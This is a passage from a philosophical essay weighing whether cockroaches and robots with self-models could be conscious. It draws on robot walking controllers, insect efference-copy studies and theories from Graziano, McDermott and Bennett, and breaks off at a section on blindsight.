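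4. The controller tries out the winning movement on the body model for four simulated seconds, or three to four steps. If the model becomes unstable, the controller resets it to the robot's actual posture and picks another movement.
5. If the model stays stable, the switch flips back and the robot makes the movement. If the movement fails on the robot, the search begins again.

In one run, the controller first tried making the left hind leg push backward again, and the model became unstable. It then tried a backward step with the left middle leg, a movement that normally occurs only when the robot walks backward. This put a foot where the body needed support. The robot then took the same step and almost immediately resumed regular walking.

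Schilling and Cruse also ran 100 simulations in which one randomly chosen leg landed about five centimetres too far forward, a third of a normal step. The reflexes were sufficient every time. In another 100 simulations, they did the same to two legs. The robot ran into trouble in eight of these, and the planner found a solution each time. In two of the eight, slowing down was enough.

The planner therefore does something that the reflexes cannot, but the robot seldom needs it. The planner is also tiny, with about six units and three simple layers. It discards each solution once the robot has carried it out, so if the robot got into the same posture a minute later, the search would start again from the beginning. Turner's trained cockroaches were better at learning from experience.

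A stick insect would rarely have this problem, because its feet grip the surface. According to *Walknet, a bio-inspired controller for hexapod walking*, a body model that the controller can manipulate in this way is "most probably" beyond insects. If so, this robot, unlike a cockroach, can imagine its own movements, although the cockroach is better at nearly everything else.

### Robots that learn their shape or find their way home

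Schilling and Cruse gave their robot a ready-made body model. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson had built a robot in 2006 that worked out its own shape. As Schilling and Cruse describe it, the robot had four legs and eight joints. It made random movements, recorded its sensor readings, and used the results to choose among several hypotheses about how its body was put together. It then tried out ways of walking on the chosen model and used the one that earned the highest reward to control its real legs. It kept learning, so it could detect that damage had changed its shape and update the model.

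This may support premise 2, the claim that flexible choice requires a self-other model, less than it seems to. Walking on a damaged body takes a lot of flexibility, but Schilling and Cruse also describe a six-legged robot by Cully and colleagues that adapts to a lost leg without any explicit body model. Before the robot first walked, a computer prepared a large map of possible gaits. When something goes wrong, the robot tries alternatives from the map on its real legs. Schilling and Cruse say that this map approximates an incomplete body model, since it reflects some of the movements the body can make. That may be true, but if a stored list of gaits counts as a self-other model, premise 2 becomes a weak claim. Walknet also copes with a lost leg, using only its reflexes.

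Other robots represent where they are instead of what shape they have. Stone and colleagues (2017) modelled how the bee's central complex might combine direction and distance to keep track of the way home, and used the model to steer a robot. Their model resembles the insect brain more closely than reaCog does, and Klein and Barron base much of their case on the central complex. But the model needs only a heading and a running record of the journey, which together give the robot's location and nothing else about its body.

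More recent work on walking robots has moved towards body models that the robot learns. *Walknet* already runs on the physical robot HECTOR. *Integrative Biomimetics of Autonomous Hexapedal Locomotion* describes a neural network for HECTOR that can form a representation of the body from what the robot has learned about its own motor abilities. The robot can then use it to make decisions.

### Which parts of the self-other model they have

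None of these robots clearly meets all of premise 3, which requires a model that separates self from other and assigns values to the agent's options. ReaCog represents its own body in detail but not the obstacles around it, so its model includes hardly anything other than the robot itself. Schilling and Cruse say they would have to extend the model to cover tools, objects and obstacles.

The planner's values are just as limited, since it evaluates movements only by whether the body stays stable. It has nothing that corresponds to hunger, so it never has to weigh a stable posture against finding food. Beer's simulated cockroach, by contrast, had something like hunger but no model of its body.

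Engineers could add the missing parts, and to some extent they have. *How and to what end may consciousness contribute to action?* (Cruse and Schilling, 2013) describes a version that includes a navigation network modelled on insects. It can choose to go home or to one of several food sources whose locations it has learned, and it ignores landmarks that aren't on the route it is following. Adding an energy store, a few competing needs and a model of nearby objects would be hard, but nobody has given a reason to think it impossible. A defender of premise 3 can therefore say that today's robots fall short, but needs another answer for a robot with all the parts.

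### Whether "conscious" is only a new label

The biologist Shelley Adamo thinks existing robots are a problem for Klein and Barron's definition of consciousness. In *Consciousness explained or consciousness redefined?* (2016), she objects that the definition is very narrow, leaving out self-awareness and most of the other things people associate with consciousness. Insects meet it because it requires only a form of information processing, but so do some self-navigating robots that have circuits for motivation and build an integrated simulation of themselves in space. As her title suggests, she suspects that Klein and Barron have redefined consciousness instead of explaining it. We would learn nothing new about the robot by calling its simulation "consciousness".

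Adamo's objection is slightly unfair, because Klein and Barron use "consciousness" to mean phenomenal consciousness and propose that the information processing produces it. Saying that a fever is a temperature above 38 degrees is a definition, while saying that a certain bacterium causes fever is a hypothesis that a thermometer could help refute. Klein and Barron offer a hypothesis, but no comparable instrument measures experience. Adamo is right that if we can only check whether something is conscious by looking for the processing again, the hypothesis is hard to distinguish from a definition.

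The neuroscientist Morten Overgaard writes in *Insect Consciousness* (2021) that robots arguably "have" knowledge about the objects around them, because knowledge is a state that makes certain kinds of behaviour possible. Subjective experience has no such functional definition. So we could list everything reaCog's body model does and still not know whether the robot feels anything, unless some theory connected those functions to experience.

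Researchers can't get around this by measuring experience, either. They can ask people what they experience or use an indirect sign, such as a pattern of brain activity that usually accompanies seeing something. But they only know what such a sign means because people once reported what they saw while it occurred. Insects can't make such reports, and Overgaard argues that researchers can't simply apply signs from human brains to an animal with such a different nervous system. Robots are even harder to assess, because an engineer could program one to say it was in pain, and the statement would only be evidence of the programming.

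Overgaard leaves open the possibility that insects are conscious. On a theory he helped to develop, information is conscious to some degree when it is available for certain kinds of action, as part of a strategy that represents the individual's current situation. The theory doesn't require any particular brain structure, so if it is right, insects are very likely conscious. It would also be difficult to deny that robots can be conscious on this theory, because ReaCog's body model holds the robot's present posture and makes it available for both ordinary walking and planning.

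### The designers' own view

Cruse and Schilling write that they do not want to attribute consciousness to their robot "in any sense". They use its controller to find out which psychological terms apply to something whose workings they fully understand.

They find that several of these terms apply to the controller. It has a kind of attention, because the same touch on a leg has different effects depending on whether the leg is swinging or pushing. It has intentions, because a goal such as a particular food source determines how it responds to what its sensors detect. They also credit it with volition, since the planner's choices depend on predicted effects and an observer could not forecast them from the situation alone. This unpredictability comes from random noise, which is a poor basis for a will, but the planner does reject the random proposals that would make the robot fall.

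Cruse and Schilling also think the controller has some aspects of access consciousness, because it can use a stored movement outside the context it belongs to. They find no metacognition, which is knowledge about one's own mental states. They leave open whether the controller has phenomenal consciousness.

One reason for leaving the question open is that people can act on a stimulus without reporting any experience of it. Ansorge and colleagues taught volunteers to press a button when they saw a circle but not when they saw a square. Then they flashed a circle for about 30 milliseconds, followed by a square that stayed on screen longer. The volunteers reported seeing only the square but pressed the button anyway. Cruse and Schilling infer that experience requires a special state of the network, which takes longer to develop than the command to press. Nobody knows exactly what this state is.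 Cruse and Schilling think a robot would have some kind of experience if engineers reproduced it. A robot that lacked it could perform all the functions that people currently associate with consciousness without feeling anything.

This view is reasonable, but it is in some tension with Cruse and Schilling's claim that experience is also directly connected with specific functions of the network. For both to be true, the special state must do something that is missing from the usual lists of functions. They suggest that it may stop competing processes from reaching the same state, and perhaps allow faster storage of new information. ReaCog's planner already has units that shut out their competitors, but it has no lasting memory for new solutions. It seems odd that adding one would make the system start to feel something, although it is hard to name an addition for which this wouldn't seem odd.

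### What the replies cost

A defender of premise 3 could accept that a robot with a good enough self-other model is minimally conscious. This is consistent, and its strangeness is a weak objection, since most claims about consciousness sound strange to somebody. The bigger problem is that the word "conscious" loses much of its importance. A car that parks itself by predicting where its corners will go has a simple model of its own body and treats some outcomes as bad. If that car is a borderline case of consciousness, then either people should worry a little about how they treat it, or being conscious in the most basic sense is no reason to worry about how something is treated. People who ask whether cockroaches are conscious often want to know whether it matters what happens to the insects, and on the second option they wouldn't learn that from finding out whether cockroaches are conscious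 in this basic sense.

Requiring a richer model avoids counting such simple robots as conscious. *Insect thoughts*, a Conscious Entities blog post about Klein and Barron's theory, mentions robots that only scan the positions of some blocks and calculate a path between them, and finds it unpersuasive to call this even rudimentary consciousness. The post suggests that a model of the world may be necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Consciousness might also require the right kind of complexity, or intentionality, the property of being about something.

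A requirement of intentionality may not exclude reaCog. Its body model represents one particular body, sensors keep it up to date, and it can misrepresent that body, as when a movement works in the model but fails on the robot. A requirement of complexity might exclude reaCog, but nobody has said how much complexity is enough. A stricter requirement also faces Birch's dilemma, because a condition strict enough to exclude the robots may also exclude insects. For instance, if consciousness required trying out movements on an internal model, reaCog would meet the requirement but the stick insect probably would not.

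*Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* proposes combining many indicators into a graded score, somewhat like the scale doctors use for unresponsive patients, instead of looking for a single requirement. It concluded in 2019 that agile robots and deep neural networks were "not indicated to be conscious yet". A robot is less likely to get a high combined score by accident than to pass any one test by accident. But an engineer could build a robot to score highly, as with Birch's cluster of abilities.

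Klein and Barron are agnostic about whether any machine chooses its actions "in the right way". In *Reply to Adamo, Key et al., and Schilling and Cruse* (2016), they acknowledge that the hard problem of why physical processes come with experience at all is unsolved, but think scientists should keep investigating the brain functions involved.

Agnosticism about whether robots are conscious creates a problem for Klein and Barron's case for insects, which rests on matching the functions of the insect brain to those of the vertebrate midbrain. If a robot could perform those functions and still feel nothing because it performed them in the wrong way, then performing them is not enough for consciousness. Klein and Barron would have to say which features of the vertebrate's way the insect shares and the robot lacks. They might find some, but premise 3 would then depend on those features, and a machine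 could behave like a cockroach without having them.

### Why a robot may be a poor guide to insects

Chittka and colleagues give another reason to treat insects and robots differently. At the end of their review, they consider the objection that someone could program every behaviour they describe into a robot without consciousness. They cite a review by Sneddon and others, which argues that signs of pain in vertebrates can't count equally as signs of pain in invertebrates, because engineers can build robots that show the same signs. Chittka and colleagues reply that this argument, if it worked, would apply just as well to vertebrates. They are right, because a robot mouse that limped would not show that real mice feel nothing.

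They also point out that engineers and evolution work differently. An engineer knows in advance what the product should do, and uses different materials and computations. Software that recognises faces doesn't show how the human brain recognises them, or that people do so without consciously seeing them. The point is weaker for Walknet, whose designers based many of its rules on the behaviour of stick insects. But even an accurate copy of the rules for stepping could leave out whatever makes an insect feel something, if anything does.

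Chittka and colleagues add that nature has no room for the waste of producing creatures that only pretend to "tick boxes" on tests of consciousness. This goes too far, because an insect without experience would not be pretending. The boxes are criteria that researchers drew up, and the insect's ability to find flowers and avoid spiders would be just as useful to it without experience.

Their last argument is more interesting. Scientists often say that consciousness evolved in humans because emotions help people learn, or because attention helps them survive. If insects learn and pay attention in similar ways without being conscious, these explanations are doubtful, since unconscious processes could evidently have provided the same benefits in humans. This is a problem for anyone who accepts the explanations for humans but denies that insects feel anything. They could still give up the explanations,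 or say that human consciousness is useful for something insects don't do.

On this reasoning, the robot is not evidence against the claim that insects may be conscious, but the reasoning doesn't show that the robot is conscious either. Engineers may produce the same abilities in a different way, so Chittka and colleagues can accept that a mechanical cockroach could be unconscious and still think that a living one may be conscious.

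### Modelling one's own attention

Some researchers who are quite willing to call machines conscious think a model of the body is the wrong kind of model for consciousness. They think a conscious system has to represent its own perceiving or attending, not just its body.

In *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott describes a robot standing next to a bomb with a lit fuse. The robot predicts what will happen around it using a model that includes a symbol for the robot itself. The model predicts that the robot will be destroyed. This makes the robot roll away, so the prediction turns out to be false. The model can't represent the whole chain of causes, because it would have to contain a complete copy of itself. It therefore has to treat the robot's next action as open and everything else as caused. McDermott thinks this is all free will amounts to, and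 that many mammals probably have it.

McDermott then imagines a robot searching a burning building for a baby. A reflex to move away from heat would not get the robot out of the building, so it has to plan, and it may have good reasons to stay. While it stays, its heat sensor readings keep taking up computing resources. The robot classifies the heat as something to escape from, and it has no further reason for doing so. McDermott concludes that the robot's perception of the fire has something like a quale of unpleasantness, where a quale is the way an experience feels.

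So far, this is a sophisticated version of valence. The hunger of Beer's simulated cockroach also influenced behaviour without further reason, although it could not compete with a plan. For full phenomenal consciousness, McDermott requires a system to model itself as having experiences. ReaCog doesn't do this, because its model represents where the left middle leg is but not that the robot senses it.

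In *The Attention Schema Theory* (2017), the neuroscientist Michael Graziano imagines asking a robot about an apple in its hand. If the robot has a model of the apple, it can describe the apple. If it also has a model of its body, it can describe its arm and say that its hand is holding the apple. But even with both models, it lacks the information to say whether it is aware of the apple. Graziano compares this to asking a digital camera whether it is aware of the picture it just took.

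He argues that the robot needs an attention schema. Attention here means that the brain processes some signals more deeply than others, so that those signals have more influence on memory and action. An attention schema is a simplified model of this process that helps the brain control it. The model leaves out the neurons, just as a person's sense of their own arm leaves out the muscle fibres. A system with such a model represents itself as having a non-physical hold on the apple, and if it can speak, it will say that it is aware of the apple.

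By this standard, reaCog is unconscious, even though Schilling and Cruse call its planner an "attention system". The planner focuses on one movement at a time, but nothing in the controller describes that focusing. The closest thing is a layer that records which movements the controller has already tested. This record is like a shopping list with some items crossed out, which few people would say represents the shopper's attention, though a very generous reader might call the record the beginning of an attention schema.

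A cockroach would probably fail too, although the evidence is thin. It can't say that it is aware of anything, but an attention schema could help an animal control its attention even if it can't speak. The best evidence from insects comes from bees. Chittka and colleagues report that honeybees can't learn to tell two camouflaged shapes apart through long training alone, but can do so after seeing the shapes without camouflage. So bees can learn what to look for, which shows that they direct their attention but doesn't show that they have a model of it.

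In another experiment, Perry and Barron gave honeybees visual tasks of varying difficulty, with sugar for a correct choice and bitter quinine for a mistake, and let them leave without choosing. The bees left more often when the task was hard, which improved their success rate, and they applied the same strategy to a new task. They may have been monitoring how certain they were. But Chittka and colleagues acknowledge that a series of learned associations could also explain the result. For example, the bees may have learned to leave whenever two patterns looked alike.

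If McDermott and Graziano are right and cockroaches have no such model, cockroaches are not conscious, and a machine could be as intelligent as one without being conscious either. Engineers could still make the machine conscious by adding such a model, though it wouldn't need one to find food. Graziano thinks current technology is good enough to build one.

Graziano's theory explains claims about experience better than it explains experience itself. He says it concerns how a brain comes to claim that it is aware, and why it becomes so certain of this. That may be all there is to explain. But someone who has burned a hand will probably think the pain was there before any model of attention described it, and might think the same about a cockroach on a hot stove. To persuade that person, Graziano would have to show that an animal with no model of its own attention has no pain. He can't use the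 cockroach to show this, because it makes no claims for his theory to explain.

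## Telling self from other, and modelling other minds

The self-other argument requires a model that separates the agent from everything else or, in stronger versions, from other agents. It doesn't require a model of attention. The argument changes a good deal depending on which sense of "other" is meant. A cockroach that feels a puff of air may need to tell whether something is coming or its own movement stirred the air, which requires separating its own movements from the rest of the world. To work out whether a person in the kitchen has seen it, the cockroach would need a model of what that person perceives, but it can do without one by running from any sudden draught.

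The argument proves nothing if "other" means the rest of the world in premise 2 and other minds in premise 3. If it means the rest of the world in both, premise 2 is fairly plausible, because nearly every animal that moves has to deal with the effects of its own movement, but premise 3 implies that consciousness requires very little. If it means other minds in both, premise 3 sounds more convincing, since a creature that can imagine how it looks to somebody else has much of what people usually call self-awareness, but premise 2 fails for cockroaches. The rule that reproduced how Halloy's cockroaches chose a shelter depended on how many companions were there, not on what any of them perceived.

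### How a fly tells that it has moved

*A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) traces the idea of the efference copy to 1950, when a German and an American laboratory proposed it independently. The German researchers, von Holst and Mittelstaedt, started from a puzzle about flies. When its surroundings move to the right, a fly reflexively turns right to keep its view steady. When the fly itself turns left, everything it sees also moves to the right, yet the reflex doesn't turn it back.

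Von Holst and Mittelstaedt twisted a blowfly's head upside down, which reversed the direction in which its surroundings seemed to move. Once the fly started moving, it kept circling. They concluded that the brain uses a copy of the motor command to cancel the visual motion that the movement should produce. In the twisted fly, the copy added to the visual motion instead, so the reflex that turns a fly to follow moving surroundings kept driving it further round. If flies simply switched this reflex off while they moved, the twist would have made no difference.

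Roger Sperry got the same circling from a fish by rotating one of its eyes and covering the other. The circling stopped when he removed the part of the midbrain that received input from the rotated eye. He inferred that the midbrain combines vision with signals about movement, as Merker's theory requires. But the surgery also left the fish unable to see through its only uncovered eye, which would presumably have stopped the circling even if the two were combined elsewhere.

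### One neuron that turns down a cricket's hearing

A male cricket has the same problem with sound. He sings by rubbing his forewings together, his ears are on his front legs, and the song is about 100 decibels at its source. Sound this loud dulls the response to quieter sounds. In *Corollary Discharge Inhibition of Ascending Auditory Neurons in the Stridulating Cricket*, Poulet and Hedwig played imitation song to resting crickets. An auditory neuron then responded to a quieter test sound with bursts that were 21 per cent smaller.

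To find out how a singing cricket avoids this, the experimenters injected a drug into the brain that makes crickets sing, and removed one forewing from some of the animals. These crickets made the movements of singing without any sound, so the experimenters could control what they heard. Imitation song played between chirps made the neuron fire bursts of about five spikes, at 337 per second. During the silent chirps, it fired only one or two spikes, at 97 per second. The damping was strongest at the moments in each wingbeat when the cricket's own song would have excited the neuron most.

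Sensations from the moving wing could have caused the damping. So Poulet and Hedwig cut the nerves to and from the thorax in other crickets, whose nervous systems then produced the commands for singing without any movement. The damping persisted, so it must have come from the commands.

Poulet and Hedwig (2006), in *The cellular basis of a corollary discharge*, then traced the damping to a single identified neuron, one of a pair. Making this neuron fire suppressed the auditory neurons, and silencing it during song removed the suppression. It receives its input in the thoracic ganglion that controls the wing muscles, but it does not help produce the song.

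### Whether a mechanism this cheap can carry premise 3

The cricket separates its own song from other sounds and acts on the difference. If that is enough for consciousness in the most basic sense, then one pair of neurons can determine whether an animal is conscious. These neurons act largely outside the brain, in the part of the body that a headless insect keeps. A walkie-talkie does something similar when it mutes its speaker while someone holds down the talk button.

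One could reply that the cricket's mechanism is too crude to count as a model. Fukutomi and Carlson distinguish a corollary discharge from an efference copy in the narrow sense. A corollary discharge is any signal from the motor system that affects how an animal processes sensation, while an efference copy subtracts the particular sensation that the movement should cause. The cricket has a corollary discharge, but nothing in its damping represents what the song sounds like. According to *A primer on corollary discharges*, animals of various other species hear less keenly while they vocalise, but not when experimenters distort the sound of the voice. Their signal therefore seems to carry information about how the voice should sound.

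The best evidence of a prediction comes from African fish that emit electric pulses and also sense the weak electric fields of their prey. Each pulse interferes with this sense for about a tenth of a second. Bell paralysed one of these fish so that its brain's commands no longer produced pulses, then delivered an artificial pulse after each command. Neurons in the region that first processes these signals responded strongly at first but hardly at all after several minutes. When Bell then left out the artificial pulse, the command alone produced a response that looked like the original turned upside down, because the fish's brain had learned what sensation to expect and had been subtracting it.

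This is a model of the effects of one's own actions, but it gives little support to premise 3, because the circuit closely resembles the cerebellum and people can be conscious without a cerebellum.

Klein and Barron would not base their case on the cricket's neuron anyway, because they require a single framework that combines the senses with the body's needs. The cricket is relevant to that requirement too. Its beating wings create air currents around the wind-sensitive organs at its rear, and such currents normally trigger an escape. Schöneich and Hedwig (2014), in *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons*, found that the commands for singing reduce the response to wind by 40 to 95 per cent. They recorded from a wind-sensitive neuron and the neuron that damps hearing at the same time, and found that the hearing-damping neuron did not cause this reduction.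 So the cricket has at least two separate mechanisms for discounting the effects of its own actions, one for hearing and one for wind. They are not entirely independent, because wind on the rear weakens the damping of hearing.

The cricket may also have a unified model in its central complex. But an engineer could make a machine ignore its own noise and draught by copying two small circuits from the cricket, without building such a model. Fukutomi and Carlson describe a sea slug that goes further, using this kind of signal to choose between actions. It normally withdraws when something touches its mouth region hard, but while it is feeding, a pair of neurons in the feeding circuit inhibits the neuron that commands withdrawal, so it keeps eating. Feeding always takes priority over touch, so this is less flexible than the choices in premise 2.

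### Gaps and mirrors

Bumblebees give better evidence that an insect represents its own body. Workers of the same species vary a lot in size. In an experiment by Ravi and colleagues that Chittka and colleagues summarise, bees had to fly through gaps of different widths in a wall. They first inspected the gap from several angles, and larger bees spent longer inspecting narrow gaps. Larger bees also avoided small gaps that smaller bees accepted. When a gap was about as wide as a bee's wingspan or narrower, she turned her body at an angle to avoid hitting the edges.

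A fixed rule shared by every bee could not produce this. But the bees don't need to know their own width to do it. A large bee has probably brushed her wings against more obstacles than a small one, and she could have learned which sights come before a collision. An experiment could separate the two explanations by widening a bee slightly with a light attachment and letting her feel how far it extends somewhere other than in a gap. If she then turned sideways at the first gap, she would be using something like a model of her body.

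Desert ants tell bodies apart from other things in a different way. When experimenters tethered an ant and half-buried it, nestmates cleared sand only from above its buried parts. They bit hard at the nylon tether but pulled gently on the ant's legs. Several ants often dig at once, so each has to tell its own legs from those of the victim and the other rescuers. An ant might use smell to tell a nestmate's leg from nylon, but all the ants in a nest smell much alike, so it is less clear how it could use smell to tell a nestmate's leg from its own.

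The mirror test measures whether an animal recognises its own appearance. The experimenter marks the animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, then watches whether it tries to remove the mark. *Polistes* paper wasps are good candidates because they recognise their nestmates by their faces. Wasps with a visible spot of paint on the face touched the mirror more than wasps with transparent paint, so they noticed the mark, but there was no evidence that they directed their grooming at it. Chittka and colleagues think the wasps may have mistaken the reflection for a stranger. *Myrmica* ants reportedly passed a similar test, but the experiment lacked appropriate controls.

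These results matter less to the self-other argument than the evidence from bees. A wasp can distinguish its own movements from the world's without knowing what its face looks like, and wasps don't encounter mirrors in nature. Passing a mirror test wouldn't have shown much either. Chittka and colleagues suggest that animals learn about mirrors by noticing that the image's movements follow from their own, and an efference copy and a way to compare it with what the eyes detect might be enough for that.

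### Sorting the world into good and bad

In the 2026 version of *Why Is Anything Conscious?*, Bennett and colleagues argue that a mechanism for separating self from world does give a creature experience, provided that the creature already has something to gain or lose. They begin with a single-celled organism that moves towards glucose. It has no concept of glucose or sweetness, but natural selection has built it so that some states of the world attract it and others repel it. A multicellular animal has many such attractions and repulsions at once, which they call a "tapestry" of valence. Hunger and thirst may be equally strong, but they are different patterns in it.

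On this account, an animal doesn't first perceive neutral objects and then decide which it likes. It builds its categories out of whatever goes with good and bad. Bennett and colleagues offer a theorem in support. It counts the ways of staying alive that remain open to an organism, and measures what a policy (a rule for behaving) costs in bits:

cost = log₂(all viable futures) − log₂(viable futures the policy leaves open)

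If there are 16 viable futures and a built-in category rules out half of them, the loss is log₂ 16 − log₂ 8 = 4 − 3 = 1 bit. Building in a category that survival doesn't require can never reduce this loss, and increases it whenever the category rules out a future in which the organism would have lived. So an ideal learner would build in only the distinction between viable and not viable, and learn everything else. Real animals are not ideal learners, though, and a newborn that had to learn what a predator was might die before it benefited from having fewer built-in categories.

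Bennett and colleagues call the next stage a first-order self, an internal signal that is present when the organism caused something and absent when it only observed the same thing. They equate it with reafference, their term for what the fly and the cricket do. For example, Bob has noticed that Alice wears a raincoat exactly when it rains. If he can't distinguish what he observes from what he causes, he may conclude that he can make it rain by forcing her into the coat.

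Bennett (2026), in *No Selves, No Consciousness*, proves that any agent that can do better by treating the two cases differently must have some internal state that differs between them. This is hard to dispute, because an agent in the same internal state both times would do the same thing both times. It is probably the best argument for premise 2, but it supports only a very weak version. The cricket's neuron could supply the required difference for song, and the proof doesn't show that the agent has a single model or values its options in it.

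### Preferring the rule that forbids least

Many signals or rules may fit everything that has happened to an animal so far. In Bennett's theory, a learner should choose the "weakest" correct one, meaning the one that leaves the most possibilities open.

Suppose a cockroach has hidden safely in a crack that was dark, cool and wooden, and has come to harm in the light. The rules "hide anywhere dark" and "hide anywhere dark, cool and wooden" both fit its experience. Of four places it has not tried, the first rule allows three and the second allows one. Later the cockroach may need any combination of the four, including none, and all 16 combinations are equally likely. A rule works if it allows every place the cockroach turns out to need. The first rule works for the 2³ = 8 combinations of its three places, so its chance of working is 8/16. The second works for 2¹ = 2 combinations, so its chance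 is 2/16. "Hide anywhere" would allow all four places, but the harm the cockroach suffered in the light has already ruled it out.

This calculation only measures whether a rule allows what the animal will need. It leaves out the possibility that one of the dark places is a trap, in which case the stricter rule might have saved the cockroach. It also depends on every combination being equally likely.

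Bennett's first simulation relaxes that last assumption. He generated small random worlds with between 32 and 64 possible states, each with several rules that fitted the training example. He then compared choosing the weakest rule with choosing the one with the shortest description. The two methods led to different choices in about 31 per cent of tasks. When all future demands were equally likely, the weakest rule always had the best chance of coping, as it mathematically must. The shortest rule was 13 bits worse on average, which means its chance was about 8,000 times lower. When some demands were likelier than others, the weakest rule was best 92 per cent of the time and the shortest 70 per cent, with average losses of 0.2 and 7.3 bits respectively.

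The second version is the more useful test because it could have produced the opposite result. It suggests that preferring weakness is sensible for a learner that knows little about its future. But nothing in these worlds has a body or moves, and the test doesn't show whether any insect learns this way.

### Selves as others see them

An animal with a second-order self models how another animal models it. A raven that knows another raven is watching will pretend to hide food in one place and then move it when the other can't see. Bennett and colleagues think cats probably have second-order selves too, because a cat hides when she expects her prey to flee once it sees her. A third-order self adds another level of modelling and lets an animal treat itself as the same individual over time, with commitments to keep.

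They argue that access consciousness begins only with the second-order self, because a speaker can't report anything reliably without predicting what the listener will take her to mean. But access-conscious information can have uses other than report. A driver who shortens her trip because the fuel is low needn't consider any audience. An insect that knows nothing of other minds could likewise use one piece of information in several ways. According to Chittka and colleagues, nobody knows whether insects have any idea of what other animals know.

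In Bennett's second simulation, which is about report, a speaker has to send a symbol to a listener who decodes it in an unknown way. A speaker who assumed the decoding learned in training succeeded 18.5 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. One who first sent two well-chosen test signals and observed the results succeeded 92.6 per cent of the time, close to the 96.1 per cent of a speaker who knew the decoding in advance. Bennett describes the record of the listener's decoding as a second-order self.

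In the third simulation, one player decides whether to trust a second player, who could exploit the first. In the basic version, trust never appeared when the second player stayed silent or made free promises. When the second player could pay to give up the option of exploiting, trust appeared in 44 per cent of worlds with one round and 95 per cent of worlds with five. Bennett holds that binding oneself in this way requires a third-order self.

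Both results make sense, but the mechanisms that produce them require very little mental capacity. Pressing two keys on an unfamiliar keyboard to find out its layout tests how the keyboard decodes signals, even though the keyboard has no view of the typist. A safe with a time lock limits what its owner can do later without having a self. The simulations show that such abilities are useful, but they do not test whether anything with them is conscious. Bennett says that by "no consciousness" he means none like that of humans.

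The higher orders also don't matter for the cockroach, because on this theory experience begins with the first-order self. "Other" in premise 3 therefore means the rest of the world, which again raises the worry that the premise makes consciousness too easy to attain.

### From sorting to feeling

Bennett and colleagues argue that experience arises from the way living things process information. Living things sort information into good and bad, which makes the processing "qualitative", so everything an organism learns to classify has a quality. Once a first-order self is part of all this classifying, there is something that has the qualities. On their account, what it is like to be the organism is the quality of that self.

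The meaning of "qualitative" changes during the argument. It first means that the organism is attracted or repelled without naming or measuring anything, and later that the organism feels something. The theorem about built-in categories is about counting, so it can't show that an organism that is qualitative in the first sense is also qualitative in the second. The same proof would work for a chess program if "alive" were replaced with "not yet checkmated".

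Bennett and colleagues could answer that a chess program has nothing at stake, whereas an animal can die. This is a good reason to say that some outcomes are bad for the animal. But drought is bad for an oak tree, and can kill it, and few people conclude that the tree suffers. Bennett and colleagues themselves say that a nematode worm learns by valence although there is nothing it is like to be one, because it has no first-order self. Their argument therefore depends heavily on what that self adds. In the cricket, it adds a signal that distinguishes the animal's own song from other sounds.

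A better answer is that the cricket's neuron is only a fragment of a first-order self, because such a self has to accompany everything the organism does. That would exclude the walkie-talkie, and biologists could investigate whether insects qualify by looking for one signal common to all of an insect's actions. It doesn't explain why a common signal would produce feeling when several separate ones did not.

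*Why Is Anything Conscious?* is more cautious in places. It makes the claim that zombies are impossible conditional on taking experiences to be nothing more than patterns of valence. This view of experience could be true. Hunger does seem to consist partly of being drawn to food, but the view is harder to believe about smells. Someone who has been ill after drinking coffee may find the smell disgusting for months and still recognise it as the same smell, although its valence has reversed. Bennett and colleagues could say that the overall valence has changed while most of the finer pattern underneath has stayed the same. But then the finer pattern would explain what coffee smells like, and it is unclear why anyone should describe that pattern as made of good and bad.

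### Whether a machine needs experience

Sritriratanarak and Garcia ask what an intelligent machine could leave out. They argue that "experiential awareness" keeps imagined dangers from setting off an animal's real reflexes, and they support this with a formal model of planning. The planner represents the present state of the world, including itself. It works out where each available action would lead and what it could do from there, scores each imagined future, and takes the first step towards the best one. For animals, the model includes a switch, controlled by reasoning, that disconnects the reflexes while the animal imagines. A machine without those reflexes doesn't need the switch, so Sritriratanarak and Garcia think engineers could build "zombie artificial systems of arbitrary intelligence".

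Machines that plan by imagining movements may often need a switch that disconnects the body. The walking robot reaCog tries out movements on a model of its body, using the same controllers for real and imagined steps, so it has a switch that disconnects its legs while it plans. A second set of controllers would have made the switch unnecessary, but reusing parts saves resources in robots, as it does in brains.

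A more serious difficulty with the definition is that Sritriratanarak and Garcia's own planner meets it, even without the switch. They define experiential awareness as the ability to identify a here and now, to distinguish the present from the past, and to include oneself in one's model of the present. Their planner labels each state with a time, keeps the actual present apart from the futures it imagines, and represents itself in both. A planner that lost track of which state was the present would have no starting point. So their argument shows that a machine can do without one way of protecting its body from its imagination, but not that an intelligent machine can do without awareness as they define it.

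Bennett and colleagues can argue that a machine that plans and acts in the world must distinguish what it causes from what merely happens, so on their theory it already has part of what experience requires. They can also argue that the planner's scores need a source, which in an animal is valence, and that a machine whose designer gave it fixed categories and a fixed score would adapt less efficiently. They think a human without the qualitative side of information processing would be less efficient too, and would therefore not behave exactly like a conscious human.

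The appeal to efficiency is weak for a mechanical cockroach. Efficiency here means needing little experience to learn to behave well. An animal has one short life to learn in, but an engineer can train a controller on thousands of simulated lives and then install it in the robot. The robot could match a cockroach's behaviour in the kitchen however much training it had needed.

### Where a cockroach and a mechanical copy would stand

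Bennett and colleagues arrange living things in stages. Protozoans have only hard-wired responses, and nematodes and jellyfish can also learn. Flies have a first-order self as well, cats add second-order selves, and humans add third-order ones. They use the housefly as their example of where experience begins. They don't discuss the cockroach, but it very probably belongs with the fly, because it learns and its brain seems to discount touches that its own antennae cause. If so, it would feel simple things such as hunger, but could not feel shame or conceive of its own death.

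On Sritriratanarak and Garcia's account, a cockroach probably doesn't need experiential awareness, and a machine that copied it probably wouldn't either. This leaves open whether either feels anything.

The mechanical cockroach is a harder case for Bennett and colleagues. They reserve consciousness for self-organising systems that have to adapt, are moved by valence and keep track of information about themselves. A robot with a charge sensor, a few competing needs and a way of discounting its own movements would at least appear to meet these conditions. But they also think that living bodies adapt at every level, from cells upwards, whereas a conventional computer adapts only in its software. They also suggest that the signals making up a self must exist at the same time and affect one another, which may exclude a processor that deals with the robot's needs one after another. If so, two robots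 could behave identically and forage equally well, but only one would be conscious because of how its parts worked together.

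## Blindsight: acting on what one reports not seeing

Unlike crickets or robots, people can tell us what they experience. Some people with damage to the back of the brain can point to, name or walk around things that they say they cannot see. The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz called this blindsight, and it is the most direct evidence that people can act skilfully on things without consciously experiencing them.

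### Two routes from the eye

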